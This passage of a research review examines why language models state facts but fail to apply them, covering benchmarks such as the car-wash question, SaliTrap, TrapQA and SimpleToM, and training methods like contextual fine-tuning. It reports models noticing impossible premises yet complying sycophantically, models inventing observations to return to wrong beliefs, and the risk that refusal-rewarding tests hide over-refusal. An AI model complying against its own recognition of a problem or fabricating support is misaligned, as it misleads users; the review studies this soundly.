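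Ordinary accuracy misses all of this because it counts only the questions where the requirement applies. A fairer score averages the accuracy on both versions, which equals $(1+S)/2$. Ordinary accuracy exceeds that average by

$$\frac{\text{over-application rate} - \text{miss rate}}{2}.$$

For GPT-5.4 this is $(0.306 - 0.084)/2 = 0.111$, so its ordinary accuracy of 92% falls to about 81%. All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstated the performance of each.

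By the same subtraction, GPT-4's claims about which story helped were barely selective on the factory problem, despite its enormous hint gap. After the hint, it said the tumour story had helped in 15 of 15 runs where the story fitted and 14 of 15 where it didn't, a selectivity of 0.07. For the dolphin story, its selectivity was zero. The students' scores were also low, but better, at 0.13 and 0.26. These claims are an imperfect guide to what GPT-4 used, since its answers were right in all 30 of these runs. Still, a hint that makes a model apply everything it has read will produce a large hint gap even if the model gets no better at judging what is relevant.

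### How distance competes with the requirement

Noticing sounds like something that either happens or doesn't. Li and colleagues found something more gradual in seven models whose weights are public, which allowed them to read the exact probability of each answer. They varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

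A positive score favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving makes sense if it is far. If the requirement determined the car wash answer, distance would not affect it.

The two curves had nearly the same shape. In every model, the preference for walking weakened with distance in both cases, and the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. The correlation between the curves was at least 0.80 for all seven models, and it remained at least 0.80 when the researchers replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. The table shows four of the models. "Switches at" is the shortest distance tested at which the model preferred driving.

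| Model | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, switches at | Coffee, switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Qwen3-32B, for instance, gave walking about 130 times the probability of driving when the car wash was 10 metres away ($e^{4.9} \approx 134$). For coffee at the same distance, the ratio was about 4,400. The need to bring the car moved the odds a long way towards driving, but not far enough to change the answer. Driving became the more likely answer only once the walk was inconveniently long.

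GPT-OSS-120B chose driving at every distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee, so a modest effect from the requirement was enough to make it choose driving. On a standard test, it would appear to be the only one of the seven models that understood the question. On the 100 pairs, however, it missed 13% of the requirements that applied and acted on 24% of those that didn't.

Li and colleagues conclude that the requirement influences the decision but does not determine it. This fits the six models that chose walking. It fits GPT-OSS-120B only by a demanding standard, because a model can be certain enough to drive in every case and still be more certain when the trip is long. People's confidence might well rise with the length of the trip too, if they had to rate it. The test also required the models to answer immediately, so it measures their first inclination and not what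 they would choose after thinking.

The same gradual competition can produce correct answers. In a further test, the researchers varied the price at a cheaper business that did not offer the service the person needed. In another, they varied how far the person had to get a heavy purchase home. The curves again resembled those for questions without the requirement, but they were shifted far enough that most of the models chose correctly at every price and distance.

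### Objects that have to be there

Models overlook some kinds of hidden requirements more often than others. Before building the validated pairs, Li and colleagues wrote a broader set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and tested 14 models on it. The benchmark sorts hidden requirements into five families. In the first, an object must be present, such as the car at the car wash. In the second, the chosen means must be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa on foot. In the third, a condition must still hold, such as the tyres not being flat before a drive. In the fourth, the place must offer the service. In the fifth, a necessary step or opening time may get in the way.

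The models averaged 61.5% on problems where an object had to be present, compared with averages of 82 to 93% on the other four families of problems. This family was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models, and scores on it ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It's not obvious why. People rarely write the requirement down because they take it for granted, which may make it especially easy to overlook. Some of the difficulty may also come from the cue that points to the wrong answer, which differs between scenarios. In those about missing objects, the cue was either a short distance or a quick method, and short distances were the most misleading cue in the benchmark. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and then 84% as the researchers weakened the cue, which fits the results of the distance tests.

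The weakness also appeared in the validated pairs. Pooled over ten models, accuracy was 73% when an object had to be present and 92 to 100% for the other families. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Over-application was about equally common in every family.

These scenarios come close to meeting the conditions for inert knowledge, because the researchers also tested prompts that state the requirement. One version added that the couch was far too heavy to carry. A control version added an irrelevant clause of similar length, that the couch had a light grey cover. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 97% with the requirement and 81% with the irrelevant clause, a gap of 16 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points and Qwen3-32B gained 11, while the other models gained at most 7, mostly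 because they had little room to improve.

The irrelevant clause alone made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the content of the hint. The hint states the missing fact and doesn't just tell the model that something it knows is relevant. But Llama 4 Scout had almost certainly learned that couches are heavy. It almost always chose correctly after reading this, so most of its misses look like failures to notice that the fact applied rather than failures to act on it.

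The models answered these questions in July 2026, five months after the car wash question became famous. The strongest ones had nearly stopped missing requirements, and their remaining errors were mostly over-application. But their training text may well have included the original question and discussions of it. That would help on questions where the requirement applies, and could make a model more likely to over-apply it, for example by recommending driving to buy a gift card.

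### Prompts and graders that mislead

Prompting may help a model notice requirements it would otherwise overlook. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car wash question from 0 to 85% with a reasoning template. But in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a newer model's score with the template fell from 100% to between 0 and 30% when the template was placed inside a longer prompt. Neither result shows whether the template would also lead a model to recommend driving to buy a gift card, an errand that doesn't require the car.

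Li and colleagues tested three general instructions on both versions of each scenario, using four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04, the only reliable improvement among the 12 combinations of model and instruction. Telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions left its accuracy unchanged when a requirement applied but raised its over-application by 5 percentage points, so its selectivity fell by 0.04.

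On the broader set of 500 prompts, with the instruction to list conditions, the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8 to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 51.2 to 57.8%. But Llama got worse on questions where the requirement applied, from 66.9 to 57.0%, and much better on those where the requirement had been removed, from 28.4 to 58.2%. The instruction had made the model act on requirements less often in general.

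More cautious answers alone could not explain GPT-5.4's result, because it improved by 11 to 12 percentage points on both kinds of question. The two tests differ in several ways. For example, one asks for free answers and the other offers two options. Li and colleagues couldn't trace the disagreement between the tests to a single cause. The validated pairs are the better test, but GPT-5.4 already scored 92% on them when a requirement applied, so it had little room to improve on those questions.

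A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's over-application rose from 12% to 43%, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy where requirements applied hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the harm.

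Language models that grade answers can make the same mistake as the models they grade. Researchers often use a language model to mark free-form answers and tell it what each question is meant to test. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 answers whose correctness they knew. When the marking instructions mentioned the hidden requirement, GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to question versions where the requirement didn't apply. With neutral instructions, it made no errors on the same answers.

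This gives some reason to doubt the finding in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) that switching on thinking made four models massively over-apply requirements. With the requirement removed, none of them got more than 22% of the questions right. But DeepSeek R1, one of the four, over-applied requirements in only 12% of trials in *The Model Says Walk*, where it also had its normal thinking and the researchers read its choices directly, without a grader. A grader that knew the requirement would produce this kind of discrepancy. The claim that thinking causes over-application is best left open until someone re-marks the answers.

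### Present in the model but not used

Li, Krishnan and Padman also trained a probe on the internal activity of two open models to tell questions where the requirement applied from those where it didn't. On scenarios it had not been trained on, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. The information seems to be present even in models that often answer wrongly. However, the two versions of a question also differ in wording, so the probe may have partly relied on that.

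To test whether the models use the information, the researchers took the internal state from a prompt that states the requirement and inserted it into a run on the original question. The earlier experiments moved a state between layers within the same question, but here the state comes from a different prompt. In Qwen3-14B, the intervention raised the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 600. It had a much smaller effect on questions where the requirement didn't apply, as expected if the repair is selective.

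In GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect. The researchers read this as a failure of *routing*, in which the model represents the requirement but the information doesn't reach the decision. This is a plausible account of inert knowledge at the level of a single computation, and it would explain why the distance curves shift without flattening. However, GPT-OSS-20B improved considerably when a prompt stated the requirement in words, so some path from the requirement to the answer must exist.

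### Connections nobody has asked for

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a much larger version of the problem in a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He asked why language models, which had memorised an enormous amount of human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would surely notice, for example, that two findings from different parts of medicine pointed to a cure.

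No one has ever known that much, so nobody can check what such a person would notice. Patel may have overrated people, since the students who read only two stories overlooked both. But his question is still about something that tests of recall leave out. In the fortress experiment, a model is given a problem and has to find one relevant story among three, whereas a medical discovery of the kind Patel had in mind would require finding two relevant facts among millions, with no problem to start from.

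AI systems solved several well-known open problems in mathematics during 2026, so the premise that models have made no discoveries is out of date. Solving an open problem usually depends on finding which known ideas apply, and nobody can hint at the right ones because nobody yet knows which they are. So, at least in mathematics, models can find relevant knowledge without being told where to look.

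These successes answer only part of Patel's question. Someone had already stated each of the problems, and stating an open problem prompts a long, wide search for anything that might help. In mathematics, a model can also try many approaches and discard those that fail a check. The person who asks whether to walk to the car wash gives no sign that there is anything to search for. Similarly, nobody has asked Patel's imagined doctor whether the two findings are connected. A model could be very good at open problems and still miss such a connection, because it would first have to notice that there was a problem to solve.

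## Noticing a problem and proceeding anyway

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may have overlooked that the car has to be there, or it may have stated this requirement and recommended walking anyway. A reminder can help in the first case, but in the second the model has already stated the requirement and needs to act on it.

A written mention of the problem shows that the model noticed it, but the absence of one is harder to interpret, because a model may notice a problem without writing it down.

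### Carrying sand in a funnel

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* takes its title from the famous question, but most of the paper concerns SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 tasks that nobody could carry out. In one, a landscaping project needs 300 kilograms of sand. A worker has to carry it in an ordinary open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, at 8 yuan per trip. The user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the funnel.

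The tasks contain six numbers on average, all of which invite this kind of calculation. They fall into four types:

- **Missing prerequisite (195 tasks).** A tool lacks a property that the job requires, like the funnel.
- **Environmental mismatch (164).** The setting stops a tool from working, such as a compass in a strong magnetic field.
- **Temporal or physiological violation (301).** Someone plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise a mark they received the day before yesterday.
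- **Rule mismatch (485).** Someone offers a substitute that an institution won't accept, such as amusement park tokens at a supermarket checkout.

A language model acting as judge gives each answer one of five labels. A *Strict Pass* explains why the funnel can't hold sand and stops there. A *Refusal* declines without showing any understanding of the reason. A *Sycophantic Compliance* answer points out the problem early, then plans the 38 trips anyway. A *CoT Hijacked* answer calculates first and mentions the problem only later. A *Hard Fail* gives the trips and the cost without objecting.

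The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. The paper also reports that GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models, complied in 86.2% and 81.8% of the cases where they had recognised the trap. These two figures are misleading, because they leave out every case in which the model recognised the trap and refused. The paper's index is

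$$\frac{\text{Sycophantic Compliance}}{\text{Sycophantic Compliance} + \text{CoT Hijacked}}.$$

Both labels count as failures, so the index shows only how many of the failures with some recognition had it early. To find how often a model complies after recognising a trap, the denominator must also include the Strict Passes. For GLM-5.1 this gives

$$\frac{44.0}{27.1 + 44.0 + 7.0} \approx 0.56.$$

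The last column of the table repeats this calculation for six of the models, using the paper's published rates.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Recognised it early and complied | Paper's index | Complied, out of all cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 68.2% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 86.2% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 81.8% | 56% |
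| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 48.0% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 78.2% | 58% |

In the corrected figures, GLM-5.1 recognised the trap in about 78% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 80%. Claude avoided twice as many traps because it usually stopped after noticing the problem, whereas GLM-5.1 usually carried on. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would have made GLM-5.1 look much worse at noticing them.

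But the labels are strict. An answer that warned the user about the funnel and then calculated the number of trips needed with a bucket could count as Sycophantic Compliance, even though many users would find it helpful.

These rates don't measure how often models fall for such traps in everyday use, because the researchers selected tasks that models had failed. Four strong models took turns attempting draft tasks. If a model avoided the trap, the researchers' system rewrote the task to hide the trap better. A draft entered the benchmark only if it caused a failure that recurred in most of five repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, rewrote and judged the drafts and was also one of the four models that attempted them, so its lead over the others is uncertain too.

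### Asking again without the task

The researchers then retested the cases of Sycophantic Compliance from four models with three new prompts. In the first, they kept the task but warned the model that its premise might be impossible and asked it to say so if it was. In the second, they told the model that the question was a trap and asked it to explain the trap. In the third, they dropped the task and asked only whether a one-sentence statement of the trap was realistic. The table shows how many of the earlier failures became Strict Passes.

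| Model | Warning added | Trap announced | Task removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |

The paper concludes that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But the researchers asked again only about cases where the model had already pointed out the problem in its first answer, so its knowledge was not in doubt. Hard Fails would have been a better test, since a model that never mentions the funnel's open bottom might not have thought that it mattered.

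The first column is the most useful because the short warning left the task and its numbers unchanged and didn't say what was wrong. GLM-5.1 had gone along with all of these tasks, but after the warning it declined almost all of them. Some answers would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway, but hardly this many.

The researchers also tried three general instructions on the whole benchmark with GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best one told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible, and to say so and stop if they did not. It raised the share of traps avoided from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Requiring a one-sentence verdict on feasibility before anything else helped less, raising the share to 43.8% for GLM-5.1 and 32.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers suspect the rigid format produced a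 token verdict that had little effect on the rest of the answer.

The best instruction almost eliminated GLM-5.1's failures to notice the problem, cutting Hard Fails from 27.1% of tasks to 0.4%. The model still failed to avoid the trap in 43% of tasks, so in nearly all of these it either raised the problem without stopping or declined without properly explaining why.

Every SaliTrap task is impossible, so the benchmark cannot measure how these instructions affect performance on possible ones. A model that refused everything, with a plausible explanation each time, would score 100%. This is a serious gap because one of the instructions Li and colleagues tested made DeepSeek R1 apply requirements that weren't there.

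### Wrong answers that don't show what the model noticed

A model may also notice a problem without mentioning it. *Common Sense vs. Morality* (Purkayastha, Kushare et al., 2026) tested ten small models on CoMoral, a set of 802 short stories that each contain an impossibility and end with a question. In one story, the narrator sits in the garden by the light of a new moon, which gives no light, and asks whether to stay or go inside and finish some work.

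Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the impossibility in 26.1% of the stories when asked only to answer the question, and in 84.5% when also asked to point out any logical contradictions, a hint gap of 0.58. Gemma 3 4B's rate rose from 10.3% to 77.1%. These models could evidently find many of the contradictions that they had not mentioned without the hint.

But the ordinary instructions told the models to answer briefly, and the mistake about the moon didn't affect whether to finish the work. A model could have noticed the mistake and reasonably left it out, so the gap probably overstates how often the models failed to notice. The paper suggests that moral training has crowded out common sense, but this remains a guess because the paper doesn't compare these stories with similar ones that lack a dilemma.

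In another experiment, the answer did depend on the neglected fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TrapQA, whose main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a career that could fit either person and adds one fact that rules one of them out. One example describes a physicist with a Nobel Prize and several other honours who did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant both chose Einstein.

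The researchers also asked directly about the decisive fact for each scientist separately. With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, yet it chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. More thinking reduced this error rate to 2.6%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 7.9% to 6.3%. Nearly all the errors disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, so the models could compare the two people when given the facts.

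Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequency in the training text. Special relativity appears with Einstein so often that the association outweighs the word "not". Their data rule out the simplest version of this explanation, a preference for famous names. GPT-5.2 made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one (8.2%) than otherwise (13.5%). An association between a particular person and achievement could still be the cause, but nobody outside the AI companies can count how often the two appear together in the training data.

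The models had to reply with only a name and a confidence score, so TrapQA's results don't show whether a model considered the decisive fact and dismissed it or never thought of it. The same is true of its second part, a set of 500 practical choices, where Claude was wrong 16.2% of the time and DeepSeek 36.4%.

### Mouldy crisps

Predicting what other people will do offers a cleaner separation. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models answer three questions about each story, with two options each:

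1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see inside the can, so she will pay, which is reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
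| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Scores far below 50% mean that the models were making a consistent mistake. They seem to have judged Mary as if she had all the information in the story. GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o noted the snake, reasoned about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that it was there, and predicted a call to animal control, without considering whether the neighbour knew. General advice to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score on behaviour only from 49.5% to 62.8%.

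Gu and colleagues then put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt. This hint is unusually fair because it contains nothing the model had not already produced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, with hint gaps of 0.30 and 0.59. Most of its earlier errors therefore occurred because it did not consider what Mary knew.

GPT-4o scored 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. In most of these remaining errors, the prompt already included GPT-4o's own statement that Mary was unaware of the mould, yet the model still called her decision unreasonable. The model failed to use a fact in its prompt, so another reminder would be unlikely to help.

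Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared reminders with other remedies. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. The reminder alone raised accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Another remedy was to briefly train a small set of added weights, just before each test question, on an answered question from a similar scenario. Accuracy was 37.1% with this training alone and 69.7% with both the training and the reminder.

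Putting the answered question in the prompt instead gave 66.0% on behaviour, but accuracy on judgement fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model can therefore improve at one use of a belief while getting worse at another. Saxena and colleagues also caution that an answered example may teach the model something new, so improvement does not prove that the model already had everything it needed.

### Calculating the right choice and making another

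In SaliTrap, a model that carries on might be trying to please the user. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) removed that motive in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by using a gambling game. Google's Gemma 2 27B pressed coloured buttons that gave random rewards with different averages. It had 50 presses per game, so it had to balance using the best button found so far against trying others that might be better.

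A well-known algorithm, *upper confidence bound*, settles this by scoring every button and pressing the one with the highest score. In one standard form, the score of button $a$ is

$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is its average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term favours neglected buttons, and an untried button comes before all others.

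The researchers told the model to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet in these cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the *greedy* choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choices.)

This looks like the clearest case of a model acting against its own reasoning, but the researchers extracted the scores from the model's text and worked out the highest themselves. The model may sometimes have calculated every score correctly and then misread which was largest, in which case it failed to draw the conclusion rather than ignoring it. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start of the game, it played almost as well as the algorithm, so its main weakness was not trying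 enough new buttons.

Gemma 2 is an old model that wrote fairly short reasoning, but longer thinking does not remove the problem. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs and examined the full thinking of open models that think at length. In 58 failed attempts, the model had worked out all or most of the correct solution and supported it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of these, it went back to its first, wrong belief, usually after inventing an observation to support it. The 58 attempts were only about a fifth of the failures, and in most failures the model never reached a correct solution.

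### Suppressed knowledge, compliance or no real grasp

Three explanations could account for the results of these experiments. The model may have the knowledge but fail to apply it because something else in the task has a stronger influence on its response. It may have learned in training that users want their requests carried out, and so go ahead despite the problem. Or it may never have understood the idea, even though it can state it.

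Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue for the last of these. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then recognises that they don't. They represent a way of understanding a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example as valid or not, with $f^*$ as the correct one. A *keystone* $S$ is a set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if

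$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*.$$

The name refers to Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

The researchers used definitions as the keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when classifying examples, which the researchers report as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

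Mancoridis and colleagues' argument depends on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Research on inert knowledge gives good reason to doubt this. Schwartz and Bransford's students did equally well on a true-or-false test of the concepts whether or not they could use the concepts to predict the results of a new experiment. Mancoridis and colleagues support their assumption with examples of errors they think people would not make, rather than with human scores on the same tasks.

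Their results also differ from most others in this area because their tasks name the concept. A model asked whether two words form a slant rhyme doesn't need to notice that slant rhyme is relevant. Its errors resemble those of Novick and Holyoak's students who could recall the method and knew it applied but couldn't adapt it. A lack of real understanding is a reasonable explanation for such errors.

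In a second test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classified what they had written. On the same scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time. DeepSeek R1 scored only 0.04, although it made many errors on the main tasks. GPT-4o's understanding seems inconsistent, while DeepSeek R1's is more likely to be consistent and partly wrong. Using one label for both problems hides this difference, which matters for any attempt to fix them.

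Suppressed knowledge fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on *SimpleToM* best, since repeating the model's own answer corrected most of its errors. It also fits TrapQA. Compliance can't explain either of these results, or the button game, because no user wanted the wrong answer. Compliance is more plausible for SaliTrap, where GLM-5.1 described the problem and then produced the plan the user had asked for. CoMoral also weakly supports compliance, since Llama 3.1 8B mentioned 22.0% of the contradictions involving the narrator, who was also the person asking, and 30.1% of those involving someone else.

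Insecure code is one case where evidence could separate the explanations. Suppose a model writes a login page with a security hole, then finds the hole when someone asks whether the page is secure. If the model had the knowledge but didn't apply it, a reminder at the start to consider security should prevent the hole. If it noticed the hole but complied anyway, its thinking may mention the hole while it writes the page, and permission to raise problems should be enough to get it to tell the user. If it doesn't really understand the hole, it should miss the same hole in an unfamiliar program, or report holes in secure code, which a reviewer would discover only by testing it on secure code as well.

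The SaliTrap instructions can't separate suppressed knowledge from compliance, because the most effective one told the model both to check the conditions and to stop if they weren't met. An experimenter could ask the model only to check in some runs and only permit it to decline in others. Adding a feasible version of each task, such as carrying the sand in a bucket instead of a funnel, would show whether the model was responding to the funnel or had just become more likely to refuse.

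## Changing how a model studies new material

A reminder helps only if somebody puts it in the prompt. Training might make reminders unnecessary by changing how a model stores a fact. Something similar works in people, who use a clue more often if they first heard it as a small puzzle rather than a plain statement. For language models, researchers have tried both rewriting the text and adding an instruction about how to study it.

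### Contextual fine-tuning

*Contextual fine-tuning* places a study instruction before each text that the model trains on. In *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2025) wrote ten such instructions, each drawing on a theory of learning. The one based on situated learning begins "Think about practical applications of the information in the next text." Others ask the reader to question the text's assumptions, summarise it or compare it with similar topics. Training repeats four steps:

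1. Take a text from the new material, such as a medical article.
2. Pick one of the ten instructions at random and put it in front of the text.
3. Have the model predict each token of the text from the instruction and the tokens before it.
4. Adjust the weights to make the text's actual tokens more likely, without training the model to predict the instruction.

Ordinary continued training does the same without the instruction. The quantities that the two methods reduce are

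$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contextual}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(x_k \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}).$$

Here $x$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $c$ is the instruction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts and, in the second case, instructions. The model predicts the same tokens in both cases, and it never writes the summary or list of uses that an instruction might ask for. The instruction can affect training only by changing the model's internal state as it processes the text, which in turn changes how its weights are updated. Choi and colleagues think this steers the updates towards the text's meaning. Adding the instruction makes training less than 1% longer.

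They tested the method on chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. The medical material was 121,489 journal articles and 29 textbooks, and the financial material was 306,242 news articles. The table shows average scores on seven sets of multiple-choice medical questions and three financial classification tasks. The medical scores are percentages of correct answers, and the financial scores are F1 scores, which both false alarms and missed cases lower. In the last column, the instructions were misleading, for example telling the model that the text that followed was incorrect.

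| Model and tests | No further training | Ordinary continued training | Contextual fine-tuning | Misleading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, medical | 45.05 | 45.96 | 47.81 | 45.24 |
| 13B, medical | 53.61 | 54.31 | 56.56 | 55.20 |
| 7B, financial | 61.85 | 63.64 | 67.96 | 64.55 |
| 13B, financial | 63.92 | 67.45 | 70.45 | 68.06 |

Contextual fine-tuning beat ordinary training by 1.85 to 4.32 points. Some of the medical tests have only 100 to 150 questions, so chance could account for much of the smallest gain, but the method scored higher in all four comparisons. A Llama 2 model without chat training gained nothing on the medical tests, scoring 42.28 with the instructions and 42.40 without. When the researchers also trained that model on questions and answers, it scored slightly higher with the instructions, 44.29 against 43.25. Perhaps instructions affect how a model learns only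 if it can already follow them.

### Does the meaning of the instruction matter?

The misleading instructions kept 20 to 40% of the gain in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the 7B model on medicine, they did worse than ordinary training, although the paper states that they always did better. So the wording seems to matter. But telling a model to ignore what follows may do harm, which would make the good instructions look more useful than they are. A neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about the weather, would have been a better control.

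In another control, however, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write an instruction to suit each batch of text, and the 7B model scored 46.31 on medicine, barely above the 45.96 from ordinary training. This suggests that the meaning of the guidance wasn't what helped, since tailored guidance should presumably have helped at least as much as ten all-purpose sentences.

Choi and colleagues also ran a mathematical experiment. A small transformer first learned linear functions $f$, then had to learn functions built from them, such as $g(x) = f(x) + f(x)^2$. It learned $g$ better when each training example began with values of $f(x)$ than when it began with random numbers. The analogy to study instructions is weak, because the values of $f(x)$ supply part of the answer, whereas an instruction to think about practical uses contains no medical facts.

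The main tests don't measure spontaneous application. Each medical prompt is labeled as a question about medical knowledge and lists the possible answers. The financial tasks are to label the sentiment of a statement, sort a headline by topic, or decide whether a sentence describes a cause. These tasks depend more on skill at reading financial text than on any particular fact from the training articles.

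In another experiment, which came even closer to rehearsal, the researchers collected 458 medical exam questions that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had answered wrongly and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a textbook-style explanation of each correct answer. They trained Gemini on the explanations and asked it the same questions again. It got 43.89% right with contextual fine-tuning and 37.18% with ordinary training, a difference of about 31 questions.

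A better test would be a request for a breakfast plan from someone who mentions taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that interacts with grapefruit. A model that applied its medical knowledge unprompted would leave grapefruit out. The same request with pravastatin, which grapefruit doesn't affect, would check whether the model applies the warning where it isn't needed. Testing the ten instructions separately would also be useful, because the one about practical uses seems the most likely to help, and drawing them at random hides any difference between them.

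### Restating the material

The other approach keeps the training procedure and changes the text. The table shows what a model might read under each method if the new fact were that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, an invented country. In this example, Copperton is also famous for its lions.

| Method | What the model might read |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | The capital city of Andoria is Copperton. |
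| Contextual fine-tuning | The same sentence, after an instruction to think about practical uses. |
| Varied restatements | Andoria is governed from Copperton. Copperton has long been Andoria's capital. |
| Question practice | What is the capital of Andoria? Copperton. |
| Implied relation | On this map Northbridge is red, Copperton is green and Eastvale is blue. The capital of Andoria is green. |
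| EntiGraph (linking things in the text) | Visitors to Andoria often start in Copperton, the capital, because of its lions. |
| Active Reading (a study method the model picks) | To remember Andoria's capital, picture a parliament with a copper roof. |
| Self-generated implication | Andoria's parliament probably meets in Copperton. |
| Self-generated question | Where would a new ambassador to Andoria probably live? In Copperton. |
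| Worked inference | Copperton is Andoria's capital and is famous for lions, so Andoria's capital is famous for lions. |

The storage and extraction experiments in *Physics of Language Models* show that restating facts in the training text can greatly improve a model's ability to answer questions about them. In the basic version, the model read one biography of each invented person, always with the six facts in the same order, and learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half, where it answered 9.7% correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and order, the score was 96.6%. New wording alone gave 41%, and five different orders with the same wording gave 70%.

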